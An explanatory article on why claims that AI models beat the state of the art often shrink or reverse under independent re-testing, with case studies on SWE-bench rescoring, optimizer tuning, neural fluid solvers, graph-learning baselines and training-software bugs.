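# Why many claims that an AI model beats the state of the art fail independent re-testing

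## What a claim to beat the state of the art says, and how it is re-tested

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring a model's answers. The score is often the percentage correct. The state of the art (SOTA) on a benchmark is the best result so far, or the system that achieved it. Researchers and companies commonly report that their new model beats the state of the art, and other people rely on those reports when they choose a model to use or a method to build on. When outsiders rerun the comparison, the lead often shrinks, and sometimes it disappears or the older system turns out to be ahead.

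Such claims are common in the field. Oh (2026), in *Position*, searched the abstracts of papers accepted at six large AI conferences between 2021 and 2025 for "state of the art" and its variants. The share of abstracts with the phrase exceeded 30% in 13 of the 30 combinations of conference and year, with a high of 53% at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2021. For 2025, the share across all six conferences was about 29%. A keyword count is a rough measure because it includes abstracts reporting that state-of-the-art models fail at some task and misses abstracts that claim a record in other words, such as "achieves the best performance". The true share of papers claiming a record could be higher or lower.

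Companies mostly make the claim in press releases and blog posts. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, examined 139 model releases by 11 developers in 2025 and found 231 different benchmarks in the announcements. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements, so a reader comparing two companies' models will often find no benchmark that both reported.

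### Four things "A beats B" can mean

Suppose a company releases model A and compares it with model B, the previous leader on a benchmark of 1,000 questions, 100 in each of ten subjects. The company reports 74.0% for A and 71.0% for B. B is the reference system, the existing system that the company says it has beaten. The baseline is B as the company ran and scored it, with a score of 71.0%. B's own developers might get 73% with a better prompt, in which case the baseline score would understate what the reference system can do. The setup is everything besides the model that affects the score: prompts, sampling settings, tools, the number of attempts per question, computing budget, hardware and scoring code. The evaluation harness is the software that feeds the questions to a model, then collects and scores its answers.

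With AI agents, it is hard to separate the model from its setup. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, points out that a row on an agent leaderboard describes a whole configuration, including the scaffold (the prompts, tools and control code around the model). To credit a result to the model alone, one would need something like tests of several models, each in several scaffolds.

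Grant the company its two numbers for now. Oh separates four things a reader might take from them:

1. A has the higher average score.
2. The gap is large enough to matter.
3. A wins on most of the tasks.
4. The ranking stays the same when the test changes a little.

Oh says researchers normally check only the average, which can hide large differences between subjects. If A leads B by 36 points in chemistry and by 2 points in each of three other subjects, but trails by 2 points in each of the remaining six, its average lead is (36 + 6 − 12) / 10 = 3 points, as reported.

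Oh measures the size of the gap with Cohen's d, the average lead divided by the standard deviation of the leads across tasks. Here that is 3 / 11.7, or about 0.26, just above 0.2, the conventional threshold for a small effect. The win rate is 4 out of 10, so A loses in most subjects. Oh measures stability with the breakdown point, the smallest share of tasks one must remove to erase the lead. Here it is one subject in ten, because without chemistry B leads by 0.7 points. So A barely passes on size and fails on consistency and stability. A is still the better choice for a chemistry tutor, but "A is better than B" describes these results poorly. On ten public leaderboards, more than half of the comparisons between leading models that Oh examined also failed at least one of these checks.

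### The reported gap as a sum

A re-test puts the two scores themselves in doubt. The simplest way to write down the problem appears in *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark for models that learn from tables containing text: the observed gap equals the expected gap plus the average noise over the benchmark's datasets. If noise were the only trouble, a bigger benchmark would cure it. But much of what goes wrong in comparisons pushes in one direction. Gundersen, Kirkpatrick and Coakley (2022), in *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning*, collected 41 design choices that can lead a study to a false conclusion, among them a weak choice of baseline, careful tuning of the researchers' favoured method only, and unequal computing budgets. More test items do nothing about any of those. A more useful sum has seven terms:

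reported gap = real difference + baseline shortfall + errors + unequal conditions + leaked items + selection + chance

- The real difference is the gap that a fair test of unlimited length would give.
- Baseline shortfall is the distance between the baseline and what the reference system can do. It arises when the claimants run an old version of the reference system, say, or skip hyperparameter tuning, the search for the settings (such as learning rate) at which a method works best.
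- Errors are bugs in the code or faults in the scoring that favour one side.
- Unequal conditions are differences in the rest of the setup, such as extra attempts or tools for A.
- Leaked items are test questions, or close copies, in the data that a model trained on. Researchers call this contamination.
- Selection is the gain from reporting the best of many runs, versions or benchmarks.
- Chance is the remaining luck in which questions the test happens to contain and in the random choices of each run. It favours B as readily as A.

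In the invented case, the 3.0 points might break down, in that order, as 0.5 + 1.0 + 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.1. A really is better by 0.5 points, and the other 2.5 are an artefact, a score difference that comes from the measurement, not the systems. Any term except the real difference could also work against A, since a bug can lower the new model's score too. But people who have just built a model usually hunt down a bug that lowers its score, and they have less reason to look for one that lowers its rival's.

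The sum is only a rough accounting, because its terms interact. For example, extra attempts add little on questions a model has already memorised. Nobody can measure all seven terms in a single experiment, but outsiders can equalise or remove one source of distortion and see how much the gap changes.

Small distortions matter because new records tend to beat old ones by small margins. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) analyzes SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems for coding agents to fix. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points. The paper estimates that picking the highest of 173 noisy scores inflates the winner's score by 0.9 points, and 7 of the 13 rises were smaller than that. This comparison is slightly unfair to the new records, because each old record was also the highest of many scores and carried some inflation too.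 Still, the inflation from selection alone can be as large as a typical improvement.

### Kinds of re-test

Researchers define "reproducible" and "replicable" differently. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), a report on a programme at the NeurIPS conference, uses "reproducible" for work that repeats an experiment with the same data and analysis, and "replicable" for work that uses different data. In *How to Measure the Reproducibility of System-oriented IR Experiments*, by Breuer, Ferro and colleagues (2020), another team replicates a result with the original setup and reproduces it with a new one. It is safer to state what a re-test changes and what it keeps the same. The kinds of re-test below are ordered roughly from least to most revealing.

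**Rescoring released answers.** Outsiders re-mark the answers that models have already given. This requires no new model runs and can expose faults in the scoring, but it leaves the prompts, the number of attempts and the rest of the original setup unchanged. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, did this for SWE-bench Verified, where an answer is a patch to a program and counts as correct if it passes a set of tests. They wrote stricter tests and applied them to 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 agents. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.78%. The leading agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%, which put it in fifth place. The second-placed agent's score fell from 77.40% to 65.40%, which put it in first.

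That verdict depends on the new tests, which language models helped to write. *UTBoost* (2025) had earlier added its own tests to the benchmark, and under those the same two agents kept their order, at 77.80% and 76.80%. Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests for about half of the 500 problems and UTBoost for only ten, so UTBoost may have changed the results less simply because it strengthened the tests for fewer problems. Even a few corrections can matter at the top, though. On an older version of the leaderboard, UTBoost rejected seven patches from the first-placed agent and three from the second, enough to cancel a lead of four problems.

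If the developers have published a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), outsiders can generate fresh answers and catch a score that the model does not produce or that depends on an undisclosed setting. *Published Unlearning Numbers Move Per Checkpoint* (2026), an audit of 263 released checkpoints (saved copies of trained models), shows a sensible order of work, which is to reproduce the published numbers with the checkpoint exactly as shipped before changing anything. Re-testing can take little computing time. In this audit, a full set of repeated measurements on one checkpoint took under 40 minutes on a GPU.

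The model available for download may not be the one that produced the headline score. The released checkpoint of *ConvMemory v2* (2026), a system that retrieves passages from past conversations, comes from one seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices. The headline score of 0.6560 is an average over five seeds, and the developers did not save the checkpoints from those runs. A somewhat different score from the released checkpoint would therefore not show that the headline score is wrong. Even with the right weights, a re-run does not remove contamination, because any test data the model memorised is still in the weights.

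In a **matched re-test**, people other than the claimants run A and B on the same inputs under a stated common setup. This directly addresses unequal conditions, and it also addresses baseline shortfall if the testers put real effort into getting good results from B. A common setup can still be unfair, because a prompt that suits A may make B perform worse. The testers have to decide whether "equal" means the same prompt for both or the best prompt for each, and they should say which they chose.

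**Retraining from the recipe.** In this kind of re-test, outsiders train the systems themselves, using the published description and any code and data released with it. They can find out whether the gain came from a lucky seed, uneven tuning or a step that the paper left out. If they control the training data, they can also keep the test items out of it. How closely they can repeat the original work depends on what the original team shared. Gundersen and colleagues give the example of a well-known 1998 paper in which one type of neural network beat another at recognising handwritten digits. The data are public but the code is not, so re-testers must write both networks anew. They cannot expect to match the original answers image by image, but they can still test whether one network beats the other. Shared code makes re-testing easier, but Gundersen and colleagues also note an argument that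 a re-test has more force the more it differs from the original. A result that appears only with the original code may be due to that code rather than the method it implements.

Testing on questions written or collected after training can reveal that earlier test questions leaked into the training data, or that a method has adapted to the quirks of one test set. It doesn't correct other flaws in the comparison. If one method still gets more attempts than the other, that advantage will still affect the gap between their scores.

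In image recognition, model rankings have mostly stayed the same on new data. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes an experiment with ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images built to match the standard ImageNet benchmark in size but otherwise differ from it as much as possible. When researchers trained the main ImageNet-era model designs on ImageNot from scratch, they ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. The essay warns against expecting this of language models, because each is trained on different and mostly unknown data. On benchmarks that combine many tasks into one ranking, adding weak models to the list can change the order at the top.

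### Reproducing a score, reproducing a comparison

In ImageNot, the order of the models carried over to new data, although accuracies generally do not. *QRA++* (Belz, 2025) treats a single score and a finding that one system beats another as different types of result. It measures the reproducibility of scores by how widely repeated measurements spread around their mean, and that of findings by the share of system pairs that come out in the same order.

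Repeating an experiment rarely gives exactly the same score. *Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML* (2021) cites a survey of 513 pairs of original and repeated scores in language processing, in which only 14% of the pairs matched exactly. According to *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (2021), the repeated score was worse in 59.2% of the 436 pairs that differed. AI agents can now check claims in bulk, and in *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026) they reproduced 76.6% of 1,695 quantitative claims from 20 papers.

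None of these figures measures how many comparisons were sound. If a re-test gives model A 70% instead of 74% and model B 67% instead of 71%, neither score has reproduced, but A still leads by three points. The order can also flip when both scores reproduce closely. Huang discusses two agents that scored 79.2% and 78.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a difference of two problems out of 500. A re-test could match each score to within half a point and still reverse their order.

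For the comparison itself, Breuer and colleagues recommend the effect ratio, which is the gap in the re-test divided by the gap in the original. A ratio of 1 means the gap is unchanged. Between 0 and 1 the gap has shrunk, and at 0 or below the new system no longer leads. For the top two agents in Yu and colleagues' rescoring, a lead of 1.4 points became a deficit of 3.2, so the ratio is about −2.3. The ratio is unstable when the original gap is tiny. If the original lead was 0.4 points, a shift of two problems in 500 moves the ratio from 1 to 0. The ratio also doesn't account for chance, so the new gap needs an interval as well.

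A claim *holds* in a re-test if the new system leads the reference system by about as much as reported and by more than chance would explain. It *shrinks* if the lead is clearly smaller but still more than chance would explain. It *falls within chance* if the re-test cannot distinguish the gap from zero, and it *reverses* if the reference system leads by more than chance would explain.

When a new system's lead falls within chance, the system may well be better, but the test is too short to show it. This result is very common. Huang compared all 45 pairs among the top ten entries on SWE-bench Verified, and counted a stable winner only if the interval for the difference excluded zero and the gap was at least 2 points. Only 5 pairs had a stable winner, and 39 lacked the evidence for one.

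The remaining outcome is that the claim *cannot be tested*, because the claimants have released too little. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) rescored the public results of two benchmarks in which agents try to make software run faster, but had to leave out a third, SWE-Perf, because it lacked comparable public answers. Gundersen and colleagues cite a count in which only 4% of AI studies share the raw outcomes of their experiments. Without those outcomes, even rescoring, the least demanding re-test, is impossible.

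## Reference systems that were poorly tuned or poorly chosen

A weak baseline is a comparison system that scores well below what the best system available at the time could have scored with reasonable effort. The company that reported 74.0% for A and 71.0% for B may have skipped tuning B, run an old version of it, or copied its score from an earlier paper in which B was run carelessly. Or B may be the wrong system to compare against, because a third system, C, already scores 75%. In that case A beats B but not the state of the art, and further work on B would not reveal the mistake.

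Researchers have been documenting weak baselines since at least 2009, when Armstrong and colleagues reviewed a decade of papers on search engines in *Improvements That Don't Add Up*. Dozens of experiments reported improvements, but there was little evidence that search had got better, because the baselines often scored below the median system from competitions years earlier. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (2019), Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues tried to reproduce 18 neural-network methods for recommender systems. They succeeded with seven, and comparatively simple techniques often beat six of those. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020), Musgrave and colleagues examined networks that learn to judge how similar two images are. Papers had often claimed to more than double the accuracy of decade-old methods, but a fair comparison showed marginal progress at best. In *Learning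 Rate Matters* (2026), Lee, Ko and colleagues cite an earlier case from language processing. Two published improvements on the LSTM, once a standard network for text, came from more careful tuning, and the plain LSTM performed best under fair tuning.

### Optimizers for training language models

Training a language model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers it learns, to lower its loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). After each batch of text, the training program computes a gradient, which gives the direction and steepness of the change in loss for every parameter. The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the parameters. The standard optimizer, AdamW, updates each parameter w like this:

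new w = w − η · m / (√v + ε) − η · λ · w

Here m is a running average of the gradient, v is a running average of its square, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The learning rate η sets the step size, and the weight decay λ pulls every parameter a little towards zero. Researchers have to choose η and λ before training starts.

Newer optimizers change how a model's parameters are updated. Muon and Soap, for example, work on whole matrices of parameters instead of treating each number separately. Many papers have claimed that newer optimizers are 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, meaning that AdamW would need 1.4 to 2 times as much text to reach the same loss. A real twofold speedup would save developers of large models a lot of money, yet most developers stayed with AdamW.

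In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) suspected that new optimizers had been compared with a poorly tuned baseline. Several of the papers proposing these optimizers had taken their AdamW settings from the published GPT-3 recipe. When Wen and colleagues changed only the learning rate in that recipe, AdamW trained a 100-million-parameter model up to twice as fast. A new optimizer no better than well-tuned AdamW could therefore have appeared to be twice as fast.

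One setting can matter this much because loss falls very slowly as computing power grows. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the relation as a power law in which loss is proportional to C^(−α), where C is the amount of computing and α can be as low as 0.05. At that value, a 2% change in loss corresponds to a change in computing of about 0.02 / 0.05, or 40%. So if a poor learning rate leaves the baseline's loss 2% too high, an equally good rival will look about 1.4 times as fast.

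Giving two optimizers identical settings does not ensure a fair comparison, because their best settings can differ. For example, AdamW works best with a weight decay of about 0.1, while Lion, a close relative, works best with about 0.6. Wen and colleagues therefore tuned each of eleven optimizers separately, in three phases.

In the first phase, they varied one setting at a time, tried every value on a grid, and kept a new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003. They cycled through the settings until no change helped. In one example for AdamW, a longer warm-up (the opening period when the learning rate rises) and a smaller batch lowered the loss from 3.298 to 3.263, which by the arithmetic above is equivalent to about a fifth of the computing. They repeated this search for six combinations of model size and amount of text, with models of 130 to 520 million parameters.

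The full search takes too much compute for bigger experiments, so in the second phase they re-tuned only the settings whose best values shift with scale. These were the learning rate, warm-up, weight decay and batch size for AdamW, and only the learning rate for Muon. In the third phase they fitted a formula to the twelve combinations they now had and used it to predict good settings for models of 1.2 billion parameters. When they ran the full search for AdamW at that size, the predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best.

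Against this AdamW, no rival came near a 2-times speedup. The best reached 1.4 times on the smallest models and only about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. That advantage did not raise scores on ordinary benchmarks, where the AdamW model averaged 67.15% over ten tests and the Muon model 66.98%. A claimed gain of 100% therefore shrank to about 10% at the largest size, an effect ratio of 0.1. The claim closest to the re-test's results was 1.4 times for Soap, whose developers had tuned AdamW separately for their own paper.

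### Careful re-tests that disagree

At about the same time, Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained about 2,900 models to compare a similar set of optimizers and ranked them differently. In their largest experiments, on models of 720 million parameters, AdEMAMix and MARS, which refine AdamW's running averages, performed best. In Wen and colleagues' tests, Muon and Soap beat MARS.

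One of the two explanations Wen and colleagues offer is batch size, the amount of text the model processes between updates. Semenov and colleagues did much of their tuning with batches of 16,000 to 131,000 tokens, while Wen and colleagues never went below 400,000. Small batches make gradients noisy, and AdEMAMix and MARS are good at averaging out noise. But this explanation only partly fits Semenov and colleagues' results. MARS did poorly with small batches and improved as the batches grew, and both optimizers still led at 720 million parameters, where the batch was a million tokens.

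The range of learning rates looks like the better explanation. Wen and colleagues ran a new search at 520 million parameters and generally found the best values between 0.004 and 0.008. Semenov and colleagues mostly carried settings over from smaller models and used 0.001 to 0.002. When they did sweep the learning rate on a small model, Soap and D-Muon (Muon with weight decay on all parameters) did best at 0.002, the highest value tried, which suggests that a higher rate may work even better. Semenov and colleagues may well have under-tuned the optimizers that Wen and colleagues rank first.

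The 1.1 times figure has drawn the same criticism. Qiu and colleagues argue that nobody can run full searches on large models, so the result depends on the rule for carrying settings over from small models. They adjusted each optimizer's learning rate to the width of the model's layers and reduced weight decay in proportion to 1/width. With those rules, Muon, Soap and a third matrix-based optimizer, Shampoo, stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With fixed settings, the lead shrank quickly as the models grew. A weak AdamW is unlikely to explain this gain, because AdamW got the same treatment as its rivals, and halving or doubling the chosen settings on the larger models did not improve any of the four. Wen and colleagues' check at 1.2 billion parameters, by contrast, covered AdamW but not Muon.

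In a follow-up, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) again measured a gain of about 10% for Muon at 1.2 billion parameters with ordinary weight decay. When they instead fixed the overall size of each weight matrix and of each update, the gain was 20 to 30%. But they measured this gain against plain AdamW, and the same change also improves AdamW, so part of the larger gain comes from the change rather than from Muon.

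Weight decay is important in both newer papers, and it makes a real gain of between 10% and 40% plausible at about a billion parameters. Some developers have acted on this. According to NVIDIA, the large open models Kimi K2 and GLM-5 were trained with Muon. None of these re-tests supports the twofold speedup. But a re-test can be unfair to either the new method or the old one, and it would have been too hasty in 2025 to treat 1.1 as the final figure.

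### Solvers for fluid equations

AdamW was at least the right baseline. In computational physics, researchers have often chosen the wrong baseline or run the right one with unnecessary computation.

Partial differential equations describe how quantities such as pressure and velocity vary over space and time. A standard solver divides space into a grid and computes an approximate solution on it. A finer grid gives a more accurate answer and takes longer. A neural solver trains on examples, usually ones that a standard solver has produced, and then predicts new solutions quickly. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, set two rules for comparing them:

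1. Compare the solvers at equal accuracy or at equal running time.
2. Compare with an efficient standard method for the equation in question.

Without the first rule, a solver could be made to look a hundred times faster just by comparing its run on a coarse grid with its run on a fine one. The second rule matters because standard methods for the same equation can differ in speed by orders of magnitude, and machine-learning researchers often lack the expertise to choose well among them.

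McGreivy and Hakim looked for every paper up to April 2023 that applied machine learning to a fluid-related equation and compared its speed with a standard solver's. Of the 82 they found, 76 claimed to outperform the standard solver. By their two rules, 60 of those 76 (79%) used a weak baseline, 14 used a strong one and 2 were doubtful. Papers with strong baselines tended to report smaller gains.

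McGreivy and Hakim also re-ran ten of the comparisons against stronger standard solvers. The standard solver now beat the neural one in seven, though one of those was nearly a tie. A claimed 24-fold speedup became a tenfold slowdown, and a neural solver that had been 12 times faster was now 35 to 500 times slower. In the other three comparisons, the neural solver kept a smaller lead. The most cited paper in the review had reported a speedup of up to a thousandfold over a solver on a 64-by-64 grid. Its neural solver was still seven times faster than a different method on a 7-by-7 grid. McGreivy and Hakim chose mainly well-known papers on one- and two-dimensional problems with simple shapes, so seven in ten is not an estimate for the other 66.

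Papers also tend to leave out unfavourable results. In a random sample of papers from the field, 232 abstracts mentioned experimental results. Of those, 220 mentioned only positive results and none mentioned only negative ones. To look for selective reporting, McGreivy and Hakim compared the 76 papers that claimed to beat standard solvers with 60 papers on physics-informed neural networks, which learn to satisfy the equation directly and are known to be much slower than standard solvers. If researchers reported speed whatever the outcome, the two groups would mention it about equally often. But 80% of the first group gave the speed comparison in the abstract, compared with 8% of the second group, and only 12% of the second group gave it anywhere in the paper.

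Some authors in the slower group may have left out speed because they were interested in something else, and McGreivy and Hakim call their findings evidence, not proof. Three papers are harder to excuse because their abstracts give a comparison with a weaker baseline, even though the body or appendix includes one with a strong baseline.

Later work still found an advantage for neural solvers, but a narrower one. Huang and Stuart (2026), in *Cost-Accuracy Trade-offs*, compared a neural solver with a suitable standard one on three problems: flow through porous rock, a two-dimensional fluid flow, and the air pressure on a vehicle's surface. They did not count the computation needed for training, which favours the neural solver. On all three problems, the neural solver was substantially faster when a rough or moderately accurate answer was enough, but the standard solver did better when the user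 needed high accuracy.

Training costs change the picture again. A neural solver pays for itself only after a certain number of queries:

break-even queries = (cost of training data + cost of training) / (standard cost per query − neural cost per query)

If each training example takes one run of the standard solver, a neural solver must be used for more queries than it had training examples before it saves any time overall, however fast it is. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations*, measured this break-even point at more than 30,000 queries for flow through porous rock with errors below 1%. They also re-examined the showcase application of the Fourier neural operator, a well-known neural solver, where a 440-fold speedup per query comes to about 1.5-fold from start to finish. A neural solver that wins the benchmark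 can be slower overall for an engineer who needs a few hundred solutions.

Some newer papers do follow the first rule. *DGNet* (2026), for example, varies the grid of the standard solver and plots its running time against its error, so readers can compare the solvers at equal accuracy. In that plot, the neural solver reaches the accuracy of a fine grid in a fraction of the time. The paper also satisfies the second rule only if the standard method it chose is a fast one for that equation, which a curve for a single method cannot show.

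### Outdated scores in graph learning

Ritzert (2026), in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, examined how common weak baselines are in graph learning, which makes predictions about networks of linked items, such as papers that cite one another. He used language models to collect 27,723 results from 885 peer-reviewed papers. In 67.1% of the papers he analysed, at least one method scored significantly worse than another paper had already reported for the same method.

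When a paper reports a lower score for a baseline than an earlier paper got from the same method, the difference is often large. Ritzert found that the higher score closed at least half the gap between the reported baseline and the record in 38.5% of cases. For example, a score of 84% closes half the gap between a reported baseline of 80% and a record of 88%.

The 67.1% probably exaggerates the problem, since a single low entry in a large table is enough for a paper to be counted. Ritzert did not correct for the number of comparisons, and where neither paper reported how much its scores varied, he counted any difference as significant. The best published score for a popular method is also the highest of many attempts, so part of it may be luck, and some of the scores may come from incompatible test procedures. The share of individual results that were low is much smaller, at most 29.6% on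 any one dataset. On the other hand, even the best published score can fall short of what a method can do. It is also unclear from the data whether authors ran a baseline badly or copied an old number.

Poorly chosen reference systems are also a problem in graph learning. The obvious comparison for a method that uses a graph's links is a plain neural network that ignores them. In 57.3% of the papers that report results on Cornell, a small dataset, every graph method scores below the best recorded result for such a network. Ritzert used the best plain-network score from any date, so some authors could not have known it. Still, if ignoring the links works better, a new record on Cornell is poor evidence of progress in using them.

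### How much tuning is fair to ask for

Authors can reasonably object that they cannot tune every baseline indefinitely. Ten settings with ten possible values each give ten billion combinations, so a critic can always argue that a baseline should have been tuned further.

Most of the benefit of tuning, however, comes early in the search. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026) tried 23 combinations of settings for AdamW and for Muon on small language and vision models. They then asked how much worse the result would be if they had tried only a few of the 23, picked at random. They scored each run by its average loss during training.

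| Combinations tried | Shortfall, AdamW | Shortfall, Muon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.52% | 13.66% |
| 5 | 0.42% | 1.69% |
| 10 | 0.09% | 0.67% |

Five tuning attempts recover most of the lost performance. These figures hold only for small models and for a list of settings that already covered a sensible range. Giving every method the same number of attempts is a popular remedy, but it can still favor one method over another. After five attempts, Muon is still further from its best than AdamW.

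Many papers do not make even five attempts at tuning. Lee and colleagues reviewed 64 papers on variants of LoRA, a method that adapts a trained language model to a new task by training small added matrices and leaving the original weights alone. Of these papers, 46 used a fixed learning rate. When Lee and colleagues tuned nine of the variants and plain LoRA properly, the best scores of all ten were within 1 to 2% of one another. The variants differ mainly in which learning rate suits them. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) shows how using a single learning rate can therefore produce a false gain. On a set of school mathematics problems, at a very low learning rate, the variant LoRA-GA scored 64.06% and plain LoRA 52.82%. LoRA-GA starts with gradients about 100 times larger, so it makes progress at a rate that is far too low for plain LoRA. Across eight learning rates, plain LoRA's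 best score was higher than that of most variants. Those eight runs per method would have been enough to show that the 11-point lead came from the choice of learning rate.

A team that cannot run a hyperparameter search can put its own method at a disadvantage instead. *Muon in Vision Transformers* (2026) keeps the learning rates that earlier researchers had tuned for AdamW, leaves Muon untuned, and treats the result as a lower bound on what Muon can do. This approach can only support a claim that the new method wins. If Muon had lost, either the method or its settings could have been the cause.

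Checking a baseline against the best published score takes even less work, and it seems to help. Ritzert found fewer outdated baselines on the Open Graph Benchmark, whose maintainers update a public leaderboard by hand, than in graph learning generally.

The objection is strongest for the largest models, where a single training run can use up the budget. Researchers then have to rely on rules for scaling up settings from small models, and the optimizer studies show how much the results can depend on the rule. An untuned comparison can also be useful, because many users never tune anything and want to know which method works best with its default settings. Somebody stuck with that learning rate would gain LoRA-GA's 11 points. But the gain is evidence that LoRA-GA tolerates a bad setting, whereas the papers in question claimed that their methods were better.

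## Software bugs and scoring faults that distort one side

A team can choose the right reference system, tune it carefully and still report too low a score for it because of a bug in the program that trains or scores it. A bug is one-sided if it changes only one system's score. In the invented comparison of model A (74.0%) with model B (71.0%), a bug that lowers only B's score, by two points, accounts for two points of A's three-point lead.

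An error distorts the comparison less when it affects both systems about equally. Suppose the answer key is wrong for 10% of the questions, and each model loses a tenth of its correct answers. A drops from 74% to 66.6% and B from 71% to 63.9%. Both scores are too low, but A still leads by 2.7 points. If the wrong entries in the key match mistakes that A tends to make, however, A gets credit for those mistakes and B doesn't.

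One-sided bugs are especially harmful in shared software. Most researchers build on a handful of open-source packages instead of writing their own training programs, so a bug in the code used for baselines will lower the baseline in paper after paper. Because the papers agree with one another, the low score will look confirmed. Comparing a baseline with the best published score exposes many weak baselines in graph learning, but it won't help if the same bug affected all the published scores.

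### Two bugs in the training of reasoning models

Developers commonly teach a language model to solve mathematics problems in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on worked solutions, often from a stronger model, and learns to predict them token by token. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own solutions, a program checks the final answers, and training makes solutions with correct answers more likely.

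"Mixed-policy" methods merge the two stages. LUFFY places expert solutions among the model's own attempts and trains on both together. ReLIFT alternates between the stages, using supervised fine-tuning on problems the model keeps failing. Prefix-RFT gives the model the start of an expert solution and lets it write the rest. The papers that proposed these methods reported better results than running the stages one after the other.

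In April 2026, researchers in Switzerland traced much of that advantage to two bugs in the software behind the baselines. The more damaging one was in DeepSpeed, a package that several other training programs use. A training batch is often too large for a GPU's memory, so the program splits it into micro-batches, computes a gradient for each, adds the gradients up and makes a single update. To save more GPU memory, DeepSpeed's CPU offloading option moves the optimizer's data to the computer's main memory. With that option on, DeepSpeed silently dropped intermediate micro-batches, so their gradients never reached the optimizer.

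Suppose four micro-batches give gradients of +4, −2, −3 and −3 for one parameter. The average is −1, so the optimizer should raise the parameter slightly. If the bug drops the middle two, the remaining +4 and −3 add up to +1, so the optimizer lowers the parameter instead. Half of the training examples in this batch have no effect on the model. But nothing crashes, and the model still learns from the other half, so the result looks like an ordinary, somewhat disappointing baseline.

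The other bug was in how OpenRLHF, one of the programs that use DeepSpeed, averaged the loss. The loss for a batch should be the average over all its tokens. OpenRLHF averaged within each micro-batch first and then averaged those averages, which gives too much weight to tokens in micro-batches with fewer tokens. If one micro-batch has 100 tokens with an average loss of 2.0 and another has 900 tokens with an average of 1.0, the correct loss is (200 + 900) / 1,000 = 1.1. The average of the averages is 1.5, because each token in the short micro-batch counts nine times as much as a token in the long one.

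The Swiss team fixed the bugs separately and together. The scores below are averages on mathematics benchmarks for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, after supervised fine-tuning alone.

| Software | Average score |
|---|---|
| OpenRLHF with both bugs | 48.3 |
| Averaging bug repaired | 49.1 |
| Optimizer bug repaired | 53.4 |
| Both repaired | 54.0 |
| verl, an independent program | 53.8 |

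Both bugs were in general-purpose software for supervised fine-tuning, not in the code for the mixed methods, so they lowered only the baseline scores. They affected LUFFY's baseline because its developers trained it with OpenRLHF, and Prefix-RFT's because its developers took their baseline scores from the LUFFY paper. ReLIFT's developers used Llama-Factory, which also depends on DeepSpeed, so the DeepSpeed bug probably affected their baseline too, but they did not release their exact settings. The baseline for a fourth method, SRFT, was also poorly tuned, with a learning rate one-tenth of that used in the other papers.

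### The corrected comparison

After the bugs were fixed, supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning averaged 57.0 on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with the 53.2 reported for SRFT, the best mixed method. Even a shortened version, with 50 steps of reinforcement learning instead of 500, averaged 55.6 and used about half as much computing as LUFFY.

The gap was much wider on Llama-3.1-8B, a general model that is weak at mathematics. The two-stage pipeline averaged 43.7 on five benchmarks, 22.2 points ahead of the best mixed method. Judging by the training records, this is probably because reinforcement learning has nothing to reward until the model solves some problems. After supervised fine-tuning, Llama began reinforcement learning with about 60% of the possible reward. With LUFFY and ReLIFT, it began near zero and never passed 30% in 500 steps.

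The re-test was only partly matched. The Swiss team re-ran just two of the five mixed methods, LUFFY and ReLIFT, with one seed each, and took the other scores from the original papers. On Llama, those papers had used a different prompt format, which can change scores. The prompt difference is unlikely to explain a gap of 22 points, and the two methods the team re-ran trailed by even more. The 3.8-point lead on Qwen is less secure, and it applies only to mathematics. On three tests of general knowledge and reasoning, SRFT's published average was 62.5, against 59.9 for the two-stage pipeline.

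SRFT's scores are hard to check. *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* (2026) reports that the link to SRFT's code had expired and that training kept collapsing in another group's version. SRFT's developers released a smaller checkpoint, with 1.5 billion parameters, but it scored far below the method that paper proposes. None of this proves SRFT's reported score of 53.2 wrong, since the checkpoint is a different model.

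*Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), by a separate group, had also found that supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning beat the alternatives, though again only in mathematics. It found that reinforcement learning should begin once supervised fine-tuning stops improving the model. A bug that weakens supervised fine-tuning therefore also gives reinforcement learning a poor starting point.

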